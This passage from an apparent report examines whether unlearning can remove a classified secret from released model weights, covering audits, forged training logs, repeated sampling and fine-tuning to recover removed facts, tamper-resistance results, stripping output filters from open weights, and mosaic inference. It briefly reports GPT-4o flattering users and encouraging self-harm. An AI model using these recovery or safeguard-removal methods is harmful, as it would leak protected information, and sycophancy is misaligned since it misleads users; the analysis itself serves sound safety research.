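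Sparse autoencoders, a more ambitious tool, are separate networks that rewrite each internal vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Ideally, each entry represents one recognizable feature. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, rewrites a vector of 4,096 numbers as a combination of at most 32 entries from a dictionary of 65,536. It picks out the entries that are more active on the forget set than on the retain set, and uses randomly chosen entries as a control.

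If the dictionary has an entry for the secret alloy's failure temperature, an examiner could check whether that entry still becomes active after unlearning, but the dictionary may have no such entry. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026), lists several known faults of sparse autoencoders. Some entries never become active, others are duplicates, and retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can produce different entries.

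A newer tool describes internal vectors in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model at the AI company Anthropic. The first copy writes a description of a vector, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. They score the result by

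variance explained = 1 − (average squared rebuilding error / average squared distance from the mean vector)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean vector, and 1 is perfect. Their tools reached 0.6 to 0.8.

These descriptions have already helped with real audits. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with answers left in their original language.

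The descriptions are least reliable on details. Given a text about a royal dynasty, a description may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions mainly for themes and recurring claims. In the alloy case, the secret is a detail. A description such as "a metal that fails at high temperature" would be correct but useless to the examiner, while one that included "412 °C" might be correct only by chance. The number could also easily be in the unexplained 20 to 40 percent of the variance.

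All three tools examine the vectors a model produces while processing a particular text. They can reveal more than the model's answer does, but they share the main weakness of questioning, because they can't detect a secret unless the examiner finds a prompt that brings it up. Barez and colleagues write that it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss, and they list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk.

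### Comparing with a reference model

A reference model would solve the problem of lucky guesses by showing an examiner how a model without the secret behaves. Gulati and Wunder used this idea to check membership tests. They fine-tuned two small models on a set of documents, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of the documents. On the retrained models, a sound membership test should have shown no difference between those 200 and other unused documents.

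They measured this with the AUC, the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen document from one group above one from the other. A value of 0.5 means that the test can't separate the groups, and they accepted anything from 0.45 to 0.55. The retrained models had the following values:

| Documents | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| Books | 0.122 | 0.257 |

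With books, the test rejected models that had certainly not been fine-tuned on the removed documents. At least for Qwen, this was likely because the comparison books differed from the removed ones in other ways. When Gulati and Wunder used comparison books from the same source, the value moved from 0.257 to 0.523. A badly chosen comparison could also make a failed removal look successful.

They then used the scientific abstracts to judge three approximate unlearning methods on the Llama model. To pass, a model had to score near 0.5, move at least halfway towards the retrained model on the removed documents, change little on the retained ones, and predict other text almost as well as before. Retraining passed every time, but the approximate methods failed at every setting tested.

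Some scores came close to 0.5 only because unlearning had severely damaged the model. With one method, four of seven settings gave an average score in the accepted range, but the models' perplexity on retained text (a measure of how badly they predict it) rose by factors of between 13 and 49 million. These models had at most 1.5 billion weights, so larger ones may do better. The experiment still shows that a score near chance can result from forgetting, damage, or a poor comparison.

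The laboratory would struggle to make a reference model, because someone would first have to find every paper that reveals 412. If that model were good enough, the laboratory could release it instead of the cleansed one. Gulati and Wunder suggest a less demanding use, in which an examiner retrains a few times to check that a test works, then applies the test to models cleansed by faster methods.

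A model provider can also pass an audit without cleansing the weights that produce the answers. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, judged eleven unlearning methods on forgetting, retained ability, resistance to membership inference, and whether the provider could show evidence of the removal. No method met all four criteria. They measured the evidence as the average gap

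G = log p₀ − log p

where p₀ and p are the probabilities that the original and unlearned models give to each word of an answer. The gap should be large for removed material and near zero for everything else.

To fix this, they first train the unlearned model to widen the gap where it is too small. Then the original model drafts each answer, and software rejects any draft with a large gap. This greatly improved the results, and it matched a retrained model on evidence and resistance to membership inference. The method may suit a company that answers questions over the internet and keeps its weights private. But a laboratory that wanted to publish the system would have to include the original model, which still contains the secret.

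### Why secrets are harder to test for

Most unlearning research uses public test material, such as Harry Potter or the dates of historical events, so other researchers can repeat the tests, criticize them and try stronger ones. With Restricted Data, the questions and the correct answers are classified. "At what temperature does the alloy fail?" followed by "412 °C" restates the secret sentence, so a test that covered the whole archive would list its secrets. Even the question alone might reveal that this property of this alloy matters for weapons.

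Only people with clearances could write such a test, and they would have to run it on accredited computers. The classification guides that would help them choose questions are also restricted. Under the Department of Energy rules in Part 1045, agencies are to limit even the unclassified guides to people who need them for their work. As a result, far fewer critics could look for gaps in the test than in a public one.

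After a release, anyone could query the model, but the people who know whether its answers are correct might not be allowed to say. Part 1045 forbids anyone with access to Restricted Data from confirming or expanding on the accuracy or classification status of suspected Restricted Data in open literature. The stated reason is that a comment can do more damage than the publication by confirming that the information is correct or classified.

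The rule does not mention AI models, so applying it to them is an inference. But a published list of a model's answers would presumably count as open literature. A metallurgist at the laboratory who saw 380, 412 and 431 °C on such a list would not be allowed to say which was right. The laboratory also could not publicly score the answers or offer a reward for finding a real leak, because paying the reward would confirm the secret. Its staff could still test the model in private.

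Outsiders can confirm a failed redaction more easily than a failed attempt to remove information from a model's weights. When reporters copied the text from under the black bars in the Manafort filing, they knew they had the original words. A model that answers "412" when asked for a secret number may be recalling the number or making it up. This uncertainty protects the secret somewhat, since a spy may not know which answer to believe, but it also makes public testing much less informative.

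Invented facts offer a partial solution. Before training, the laboratory could add papers about a nonexistent alloy to the training data, then later apply the same unlearning method to those facts as to the real secrets. It could publish the questions and answers about the alloy and let outsiders search for leaks. For a fair test, many other papers would have to depend on the invented facts. Otherwise those facts would resemble Deeb and Roger's random birthdays, which some methods removed much more thoroughly than historical dates.

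### Can anyone prove that training never used the secret?

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that nobody can prove from the final weights alone that data has been removed from a model, because different training data can produce the same model. Liu (2024) gives a simple example in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*. If several points lie exactly on a straight line, removing one does not change the line that fits the data, so nobody can tell from the line whether that point was included.

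Neural networks allow something similar because training usually averages the corrections from a small batch of texts before changing the weights. Suppose one text would change a weight by 2 units and another by 4, for an average of 3. Two other texts that would change it by 1 and 5 have the same effect. Matching the change to every weight at once is much harder, but Thudi and colleagues found substitute batches whose effects came very close.

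A dishonest developer could exploit this by forging the training log. An honest log records each batch and the weights after each step, so that an auditor can repeat the steps. The developer could replace every batch that contained the secret with a harmless one in the log, leave the model unchanged, and claim that the model had never seen the secret. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can check only whether the developer carried out a suitable procedure. Liu writes that "the algorithm is the proof" for methods that retrain without the unwanted data.

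Later work suggests that such forgeries are easier to detect than they first seemed. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, repeated training steps to measure how much the results vary without any forgery. They vary slightly because computers can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. The errors from existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who recomputed those steps would notice them.

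There is also a theoretical reason to expect forgery to be difficult. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, consider all the data points that could imitate a given training step to within an error ε. Under certain conditions, the size of this set shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of dimensions in the data and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 100, halving the permitted error reduces this limit by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. A forger would therefore need very unusual data, which an auditor might recognize.

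Both replies concern the audit of a training log, so neither offers a way to prove anything from the final weights alone. They do make a procedural audit more credible. *zkUnlearner* (2025) goes further by using zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a computation was correct without disclosing its inputs. An outside auditor might use them to verify the laboratory's unlearning run without seeing classified documents. The proof would cover only the documents the laboratory chose to remove, and could not show that the remaining papers do not reveal 412.

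The impossibility argument also matters less for secrecy than for privacy. Someone who asks a company to delete personal data may want proof that the company no longer uses it, but an Energy Department official has to decide whether the weights contain or reveal the failure temperature, regardless of how it got there. A model trained without the secret sentence, but able to derive 412 from other papers, would pass a perfect audit of its training and still be classified. The official's main obstacle is that no test can include every prompt. Liu points out that an audit is possible if the auditor cares only about a specified set of inputs, but the official can't specify in advance what an adversary will try.

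### Would a stated error rate be enough?

The strongest argument for accepting imperfect checks of weights is that document reviewers also miss secrets. The Energy Department's recheck of released records found about one classified page in 31,000. Part 1045 accounts for mistakes by requiring agencies to periodically check a sample of their classification decisions for accuracy.

A model could even appear to do better than paper if judged by a measured error rate. If it answered about 93,000 independent questions without a leak, we could be 95 percent confident that its leak rate was below one in 31,000. Software could easily ask that many.

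But an error rate per page and an error rate per question measure different risks. A reader who has finished every page of an archive has nothing left to find, while a model's users can keep inventing questions. If a model leaked on one question in 31,000, someone who asked 93,000 similar questions would have a 95 percent chance of getting at least one leak. The user might not recognize a single 412 among thousands of wrong numbers, but could well notice if one unusual form of question always produced it.

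The release as a whole is a better unit of comparison. If the laboratory's 401 documents average 40 pages, the archive has about 16,000 pages. If reviewers miss one page in 31,000 and their mistakes are random, a review of the whole archive has about a 40 percent chance of missing at least one classified page. Researchers could test cleansing by putting invented secrets in many models, cleansing them, and having a skilled team attack each one. If the team recovered no secrets from 60 models in a row, researchers could be 95 percent confident that cleansing fails less than about 5 percent of the time. By this measure, cleansing could meet a stricter standard than document review does.

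No one is known to have run such a trial on large models, and Gulati and Wunder's audit used only three training runs for each setting. Unlearning can also have the same average error rate as human review but carry a small chance of releasing the whole archive at once. Suppose an archive contains 1,000 secrets. Reviewers who have a 1 percent chance of missing each one will let about 10 through. An unlearning method with a 1 percent chance of complete failure also lets through 10 on average, but it releases none 99 times out of 100 and all 1,000 the other time. Relearning tests suggest that unlearned facts do tend to return together.

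## What can a holder of released weights do that a reader of a redacted page cannot?

An examiner eventually has to stop testing and approve or refuse a release. People who download the approved weights can keep testing them for years, using methods the examiner never tried. The laboratory could share its work on the alloy by publishing the redacted report, letting people question the cleansed model through a company's service, or publishing the weights. These options differ in what an outsider can try and who can intervene.

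| | Redacted page | Model behind a company's service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the holder can try | Measure gaps, compare copies, search other records | Ask questions | Ask questions, read probabilities and internal vectors, round the weights, train the model further |
| How often | Without limit | As often as the company allows | As often as the holder's computers allow |
| Who can see the attempts | Nobody | The company | Nobody |
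| Who can stop them | Nobody | The company | Nobody |

### Controls that stay with the company

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users only exchange text with it. The provider can check who its customers are, record their questions, and close the accounts of people who seem to be looking for the failure temperature. It can also add an output filter, a separate program that checks each answer and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic and the NNSA, for example, have built a classifier that flags worrying conversations about nuclear technology.

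None of this protects a released model. The filter is not part of the weights, so a holder can run the model without it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such filters trivial to disable, and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) adds that controls on who may use a model also stop working once its weights are public. In the alloy example, the laboratory might not be able to publish the filter, because a program that blocks only the correct temperature has to contain that temperature in some form and would be classified too.

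A provider can also withdraw a hosted model. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month and which nobody can reliably withdraw. Withdrawing a hosted model limits a leak, but it doesn't erase the answers that users have already saved.

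Some methods fall between hosting and full release. A developer can publish most of a model and keep a few layers on its own servers, so nobody can run the model without the developer's help. But attackers can easily reconstruct small missing portions, and researchers do not yet know how much harder it would be to reconstruct larger ones. A developer can also encrypt a model so that it works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Existing systems of this kind can handle models with tens of millions of weights, roughly a thousandth the size of the laboratory's 70-billion-weight model.

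### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Language models usually pick each token at random, according to the probabilities they compute, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose the cleansed model gives the failure temperature as 412 °C once in 1,000 tries. The chance of getting at least one correct answer in 10,000 independent tries is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.99995

or about 99.995 percent. At one answer a second, this takes less than three hours. A provider might notice 10,000 identical questions from one account, but nobody would notice them on a private computer.

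By this calculation, the right answer will almost certainly turn up, but the holder still has to recognize it. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over the other 899 three-digit numbers, each appears about 11 times in 10,000 tries, while 412 appears about 10 times. The holder then has a list of all 900 three-digit numbers, which anyone could write without a model.

Asking the model repeatedly helps when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If 412 made up 2 percent of 10,000 answers and the wrong answers were spread evenly across many values, 412 would appear about 200 times and stand out. But real wrong answers are unlikely to be spread so evenly. A model that knows about similar alloys might answer 400 or 450 far more often than 412 because those are typical values.

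Recovering removed information is also easier when the holder can check the model's answers independently. Someone looking for a password can try every candidate the model produces, so one correct answer among thousands is enough. To check the alloy's failure temperature, the holder would need a sample and a furnace, and anyone who had both could measure the temperature without the model.

Someone who has downloaded the weights can read the model's token probabilities directly, without having to collect thousands of answers. Hu and colleagues used these probabilities, which a service can withhold, to recover postcodes. A few runs can therefore be more informative than 10,000 answers, but a high probability may still reflect a typical value rather than the secret one.

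### What it costs to restore an ability

A holder of released weights can change them by fine-tuning. This can restore facts that unlearning had only suppressed, sometimes with training text that does not contain those facts. It can also add abilities that the released model never had, a risk that *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) addresses. A reader of a redacted page can study the subject and make a better guess at the deleted words, but nothing the reader does to the page will restore them.

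Only the return of suppressed knowledge means that the cleansing failed. To distinguish it from new learning, researchers can give a reference model the same training and compare the costs:

relative cost = effort to restore the ability in the cleansed model / effort to teach it to the reference model

Effort can mean training steps, tokens or computing time. At a ratio of 0.1, the model needs only a tenth of the training, which suggests that the cleansed weights still hold something useful. If the ratio is 1, the cleansed weights save the holder no effort, which suggests that nothing was left to recover.

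Lee and colleagues use a similar comparison to score their distillation method. They relearn the removed ability in the distilled model, in the ordinary unlearned model, and in a reference model trained on filtered data, and measure the performance P of each:

robustness = (P_distilled − P_unlearned) / (P_reference − P_unlearned)

If the unlearned model reached 70 percent, the reference model 30 percent and the distilled model 40 percent, the score would be (40 − 70) / (30 − 70) = 0.75. The distilled model would be three-quarters of the way from the unlearned model to the reference model, which never learned the ability.

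Without a reference model that never saw the removed data, a tester can mistake general ability for leftover knowledge. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, studied image classifiers that had unlearned one category of picture. They tried to restore the category using the released model but no pictures, then tried the same on a reference model. Features learned from other pictures can help a model recognize a new category, so they looked for recovery beyond the reference model's. Several unlearning methods allowed substantial recovery, but only some of these allowed more than the reference model did.

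In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained language models with about 1 billion weights from scratch, after filtering out the documents with the most medical content. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data.

| Preparation of the model | Medical tokens needed | Relative to filtering alone |
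|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtering, followed by RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Filtering, with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20 |

For the last row, the researchers interrupted the original training every 50 steps for a step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. This worked far better than applying RMU afterwards. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent as much text as the original training used, and public medical papers can easily supply that much.

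A ratio as high as 20 also shows that how much training a model needs depends on more than the information already in the model. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that two sets of weights can give identical answers but learn at different speeds. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. Weights of 2 and 3 give the same answers as weights of 12 and 0.5, since both pairs multiply the input by 6. But a small training step changes the product of the weights in proportion to a² + b². That is 13 for the first pair and 144.25 for the second, so the second pair learns about 11 times as fast.

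Rosati and colleagues compared two models with 6.9 billion weights each, one trained on unfiltered text and one on text without hazardous biology. The unfiltered model reached 60 percent accuracy on a set of biology training questions after 125 updates, and the filtered model after 150. They then rewrote the unfiltered model's weights in an equivalent form, and it needed 225 updates to reach the same accuracy. The rewritten model had lost no knowledge, but by this measure it looked safer than the filtered model.

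They also built a model that contains no information about the right answers, which is Deeb and Roger's standard for removal, but learns them in a single training step. How quickly a model learns the answers therefore doesn't prove whether it still held them. A fair comparison has to consider the fastest way to train each model, not just one standard method.

Rosati and colleagues go further and suggest that filtering may add little or no resistance once testers allow for this effect. Their evidence for that is weaker, because the runs lasted only 293 updates and the filtered model in its faster form still scored lower than the original unfiltered model on questions outside the training set (54 percent versus 60 percent).

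### Attempts to make weights resist alteration

Developers would like to release weights that stay cleansed whatever a holder does to them. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to achieve this with a method called TAR. It starts with a model that has already undergone unlearning. Software then repeatedly simulates short attempts to restore the removed knowledge, and adjusts the weights so that these attempts fail. If θ stands for the released weights and attack(θ) for the weights after such an attempt, TAR minimizes

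λ₁ × L_resist(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

averaged over many simulated attempts. L_resist is small when the altered model still does badly on the removed material, and L_retain is small when the released model keeps its other abilities. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two.

The researchers tested TAR on a version of Llama 3 8B, using multiple-choice questions about biosecurity on which guessing scores 25 percent. They tried to restore the model's biosecurity knowledge with 26 variants of fine-tuning.

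| Method | Biosecurity score before fine-tuning | Average biosecurity score after fine-tuning | General knowledge before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

TAR resisted fine-tuning far better than RMU, but the model lost much more general knowledge. Across biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, the loss averaged 10.6 percentage points.

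*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that the resistance was less reliable than these averages suggest. Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated three of the original tests five times each, changing only the random numbers the software used. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported accuracy near chance in two of those tests and about 45 percent in the third. In each test, the most accurate of the five new runs scored above 60 percent.

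The calculation for repeated questions also applies to repeated fine-tuning. If one attempt in three succeeds, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87 percent. An average over many attempts understates the risk because the holder can keep the most successful version. For a broad ability, the holder can find that version by testing each one on public questions with known answers.

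Qi and colleagues also found signs that TAR had not removed the knowledge. Accuracy largely recovered when they fine-tuned the model on its retain set, which did not cover the material TAR was meant to remove. With an earlier version of the model, changing the prompt format and reading the full answers raised accuracy from about 25 percent to more than 45 percent without any fine-tuning.

They accept that such defences may still make attacks harder, but they want developers to state exactly what a defence can withstand, as makers of safes already do. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

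Later results are mixed. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report that their defences resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other teams tested these defences, even the best lasted only several hundred steps. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on filtered text resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, though each attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. According to Casper and colleagues, running thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

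*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. For every model, at least one attack raised the score for harmful answers above 0.74 out of 1 while lowering the general-knowledge score by no more than 10 percent. The tests measured whether models kept refusing harmful requests, so the result is only indirect evidence about removed knowledge. *TamperBench* also confirmed that TAR lowers general performance. Before any attack, the published TAR model scored about 0.18 on the general-knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model, although part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format.

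Attackers may also come to need less skill to tamper with weights. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if attackers have AI that can do the engineering for them, tamper resistance mostly just increases the resources they need.

Most of this research concerns broad abilities, which a model can relearn from public text. Casper and colleagues write that a holder can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. The alloy's failure temperature is different because outsiders have no text that contains it. If the laboratory had removed every trace of 412 from the weights, training on unrelated public text could not bring it back. If the cleansed model started to favour 412 after such training, and a reference model with the same training did not, that would be strong evidence that the number had remained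 in the weights.

### How different is a published page?

Nobody can recall released weights, monitor what people do with them, or limit how long people study them. The same is true of a published page, and the British submarine report showed that even a government can't recall one. The operator of a hosted model can do all three.

Later techniques can also reveal the redacted text on a page. Bland and colleagues described the leak through Word's letter shifts in 2022, but it affects PDFs saved with Word 2007 or later. An official who released such a file in 2008 could not have tested it against a method that nobody had yet discovered. Later disclosures can reveal redacted text without any new technique, as when the 2007 release of the Rwanda memo supplied the paragraph that reviewers had cut in 2003.

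The two cases still differ, partly in how much a new technique could find. Once an editor has deleted a surname from a file, the remaining clues limit what anyone can learn from it. The width of the gap and Word's shifted letters, for example, usually leave several possible names, and even with a better technique, a reader would need other evidence to choose among them. Nobody has calculated a similar limit for a large unlearned model. Its weights may contain nothing about the alloy, or they may contain the exact number in a form that only a future method will reveal. That method might also expose many of the archive's other secrets.

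The other lasting difference is that a holder can fine-tune a copy of the weights, go back to the original when an attempt fails, and share a successful version with people who lack the skill to make one. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. This difference matters more for a broad ability, such as designing similar alloys, than for a single number. A reader who works out a redacted number can publish it just as easily, but no one can pass on a broad ability in a sentence.

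If the laboratory hosted the cleansed model, it could respond to a newly discovered method of recovering the secret by changing the filter or closing the service. But it would have to guard the weights for as long as the secret mattered, whereas it can let anyone keep a copy of the redacted report.

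## Can what is left give away what was removed?

What is left can give away what was removed, and this problem is much older than AI. Readers can combine harmless details in a document to work out something secret. According to this mosaic argument, a government may have to withhold a detail that would be harmless on its own. The clues are ordinary sentences that the editor meant to publish, rather than traces of deleted text such as a gap or a shifted letter.

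### Rules for combined facts

Part 1045, the Department of Energy's classification rules, covers two kinds of combination. The first is association, in which two or more unclassified facts make a classified statement when combined in a specific way. Suppose the laboratory states in one paper that it approves every metal part for use at up to 80 percent of the part's failure temperature in °C, and in another that it approves brackets made of the alloy for use at up to 330 °C. Neither paper gives the alloy's failure temperature, but dividing 330 by 0.8 gives 412.5 °C, which is within a degree of the secret figure.

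An official can handle this almost like ordinary redaction, because the two facts are in specific sentences and cutting either one prevents the inference. If the official portion-marks the papers, both sentences must carry the classification of the combined statement, even though each is harmless alone.

The second kind, compilation, covers many often similar pieces of information whose "selection, arrangement, or completeness" adds enough value to justify classification. Suppose each of the 400 papers reports one test of the alloy, at a random temperature between 350 and 450 °C, and notes only whether the alloy survived. A reader who collects the results knows that the failure temperature lies between the hottest test the alloy survived and the coolest test it failed. With n tests, that range is roughly 200/n degrees wide on average, which is about 10 degrees for 20 papers and half a degree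 for all 400.

No single test in this example is secret by itself, and many different selections of the tests would be safe to publish, so an official has no one passage to mark and cut. Under Part 1045, officials never mark individual portions of matter that they classify by compilation. They need a classification guide that covers the compilation, or a ruling from the Director of the Office of Classification, and they then protect the whole compilation.

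A model's weights are more like a compilation than an ordinary report. Much of their value comes from combining many texts, and nobody can separate a secret part from the rest. If officials applied the compilation rule to weights, a laboratory could train a model on 400 unclassified papers and produce a classified file. Part 1045 already requires a review when someone puts possibly classified information from the open literature into new matter.

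However, a compilation is a set of separate pieces. An official worried about releasing 400 test results can publish only 20. Once a model has trained on all 400, nobody knows how to remove exactly the influence of the other 380. The reader of a compilation also has to notice the pattern, whereas a model may already have learned it.

### A secret assembled from public sources

The mosaic argument reached a federal court in 1979, when the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Its author, the freelance writer Howard Morland, said all his information came from unclassified sources.

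According to Judge Robert Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the government claimed that it could censor even public information if that information, when "drawn together, synthesized and collated", threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. The magazine replied that any diligent reader could find the same data, and that other countries already had it or could get it.

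Warren temporarily banned publication, partly because of the mosaic argument and partly because he found that the article contained important concepts that he could not find in public sources. The physicist Hans Bethe had told the court the same. Warren added that even if some of the information was public, the author, Morland, needed skill to recognize what was relevant and to ask the right questions or make the right guesses. Warren compared this to the work of G. I. Taylor, a physicist who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

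Warren doubted that the article would enable anyone to build a bomb, which also takes a large industry and skilled scientists. He worried more that it could save a medium-sized country time by giving it a "ticket to by-pass blind alleys". The same concern applies to a cleansed model. The laboratory's 400 papers probably describe failed experiments and heat treatments that ruined the alloy. A model that had completely lost the number 412 could still help a user avoid those failures.

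Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* describes how the ban collapsed. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator, identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then disclosed the secret in a letter to another senator. One newspaper published that letter, and several others threatened to. The government gave up, an appeals court lifted the ban, and the magazine ran the article in November 1979. The appeals court never decided whether the government may suppress a synthesis of public facts.

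Warren had a good point about skill, since facts scattered through a library are less useful to most people than an explanation that connects them. But once several people can make the connections, suppressing one person's version protects very little. A capable language model makes this problem worse because it can do much of the sorting and guessing for a user who lacks Morland's skill.

### Facts that no training text states

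A model may also combine clues during training. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn a fact from only indirect evidence in its training text. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on short texts that each gave one clue to a hidden fact.

In one experiment, researchers hid a city's identity by calling it "City 50337" in texts that gave only its distance and direction from known cities. One distance places the hidden city on a circle around a known city, a second usually narrows the location to two points, and a third picks one of them. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away and added small errors to the distances, so that the model could not match them to memorized figures. They trained ten copies of GPT-3.5, each on about 5,000 clues per city for five hidden cities.

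When asked directly, the models named the right city 56 percent of the time on average, without reasoning in writing or seeing any of the clues again. They could also often pick out a typical local food from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries. The models had probably worked out the cities during training. A GPT-3.5 model that had not trained on the examples essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of them in its prompt.

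Another experiment was closer to the alloy example because the hidden fact was a number. The models were trained on inputs and outputs of a rule, one pair at a time, and then had to state the rule. They did well with some simple rules, even ones with large constants, such as x + 883. The training text for that rule would include pairs such as 10 and 893, but not a statement that the rule adds 883.

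Some hidden facts take far more evidence to infer. A model needs at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 percent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. The models' answers about such coins were not very accurate. But by comparing the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers, the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

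Treutlein and colleagues also found limits. The models struggled with more complicated rules, and their success varied with the wording of the question. The training data was unusually favourable, with thousands of clues about a few hidden facts and little else, whereas most papers in a real archive would be irrelevant. The researchers concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge in this way. That is weak evidence about today's models, which are far more capable, especially since GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them.

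Later studies describe related abilities. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites an experiment in which models fine-tuned to choose risky options could then describe themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines how models use facts from earlier training to make inferences about examples they see later. The laboratory would probably start from a public model already trained on a lot of metallurgy, which could combine the archive's clues with textbook knowledge. But neither study tested whether a model can infer a secret number from a technical archive.

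### Removing a sentence, a fact or an understanding

According to Sandia Lab News, the laboratories behind Chandler, the shared prototype model, want to ensure that it will not "memorize or replicate the shared data but still understand it". That goal is sensible for a model shared among three weapons laboratories but insufficient for a public release, because that understanding may let the model infer a secret it never memorized.

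An engineer could therefore try to remove three things. The easiest to remove is the sentence, so that the model no longer reproduces "the alloy fails at 412 °C" or any rewording of it.

Removing the fact is harder, because the model must also be unable to derive 412 from other facts. If it still retains the 80 percent rule and the 330 °C limit for brackets, it can do the division when a user asks.

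The hardest to remove is the understanding from which the model can rebuild the fact. Suppose the 400 papers taught the model that the alloy loses strength steadily as it gets hotter, from 300 units at 200 °C to 150 units at 306 °C. It loses 150 units over 106 degrees, so by the same trend it loses the other 150 over the next 106 degrees, and

306 + 106 = 412

Real alloys rarely behave so neatly, so an actual estimate would be rougher. But to prevent such estimates, the engineer would have to remove measurements that made the model useful to metallurgists, or somehow stop it from extending a trend.

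Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, uses the term "forget-closure" for everything that an engineer would have to remove along with a result. It includes direct statements, paraphrases, intermediate steps, and chains of reasoning that lead to the result indirectly. To find out whether AI can make real discoveries, Yang proposes removing a theorem and its forget-closure, then asking the model to prove the theorem again from basic axioms. Yang has not run this test. A successful proof would suggest to Yang that the model can create knowledge, but for an official who wants to release cleansed weights, it would mean that the model had recovered the secret.

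### How much has to go with the fact?

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, measured how hard it is to remove a fact so thoroughly that nobody can deduce it from what the model still knows. They call this deep unlearning. If K is the set of facts that the model knows, U the set that the engineer removes, and Ω(K \ U) everything that follows from the remaining facts by a given list of rules, then a fact k is deeply unlearned when

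k ∉ Ω(K \ U)

One study of deep unlearning used 100 invented people, with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details, and 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. One fact was that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. Removing only this fact achieves little if the model retains the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, because the removed fact can be deduced from them. Deep unlearning also removes enough related facts to prevent such deductions, which for some facts meant removing more than ten others.

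Wu and colleagues tested four methods on four models, removing one fact at a time. Gradient ascent could remove the fact itself with little damage. But on average, no method removed at least 80 percent of the facts that needed to be removed while keeping at least 80 percent of the others. Even removing 80 percent may not be enough, since a user needs only one remaining route to the target fact. The damage was also concentrated near the target. In the two larger models, gradient ascent damaged other family relationships much more than biographical details. In the alloy example, the rest of the alloy's metallurgy would be most at risk.

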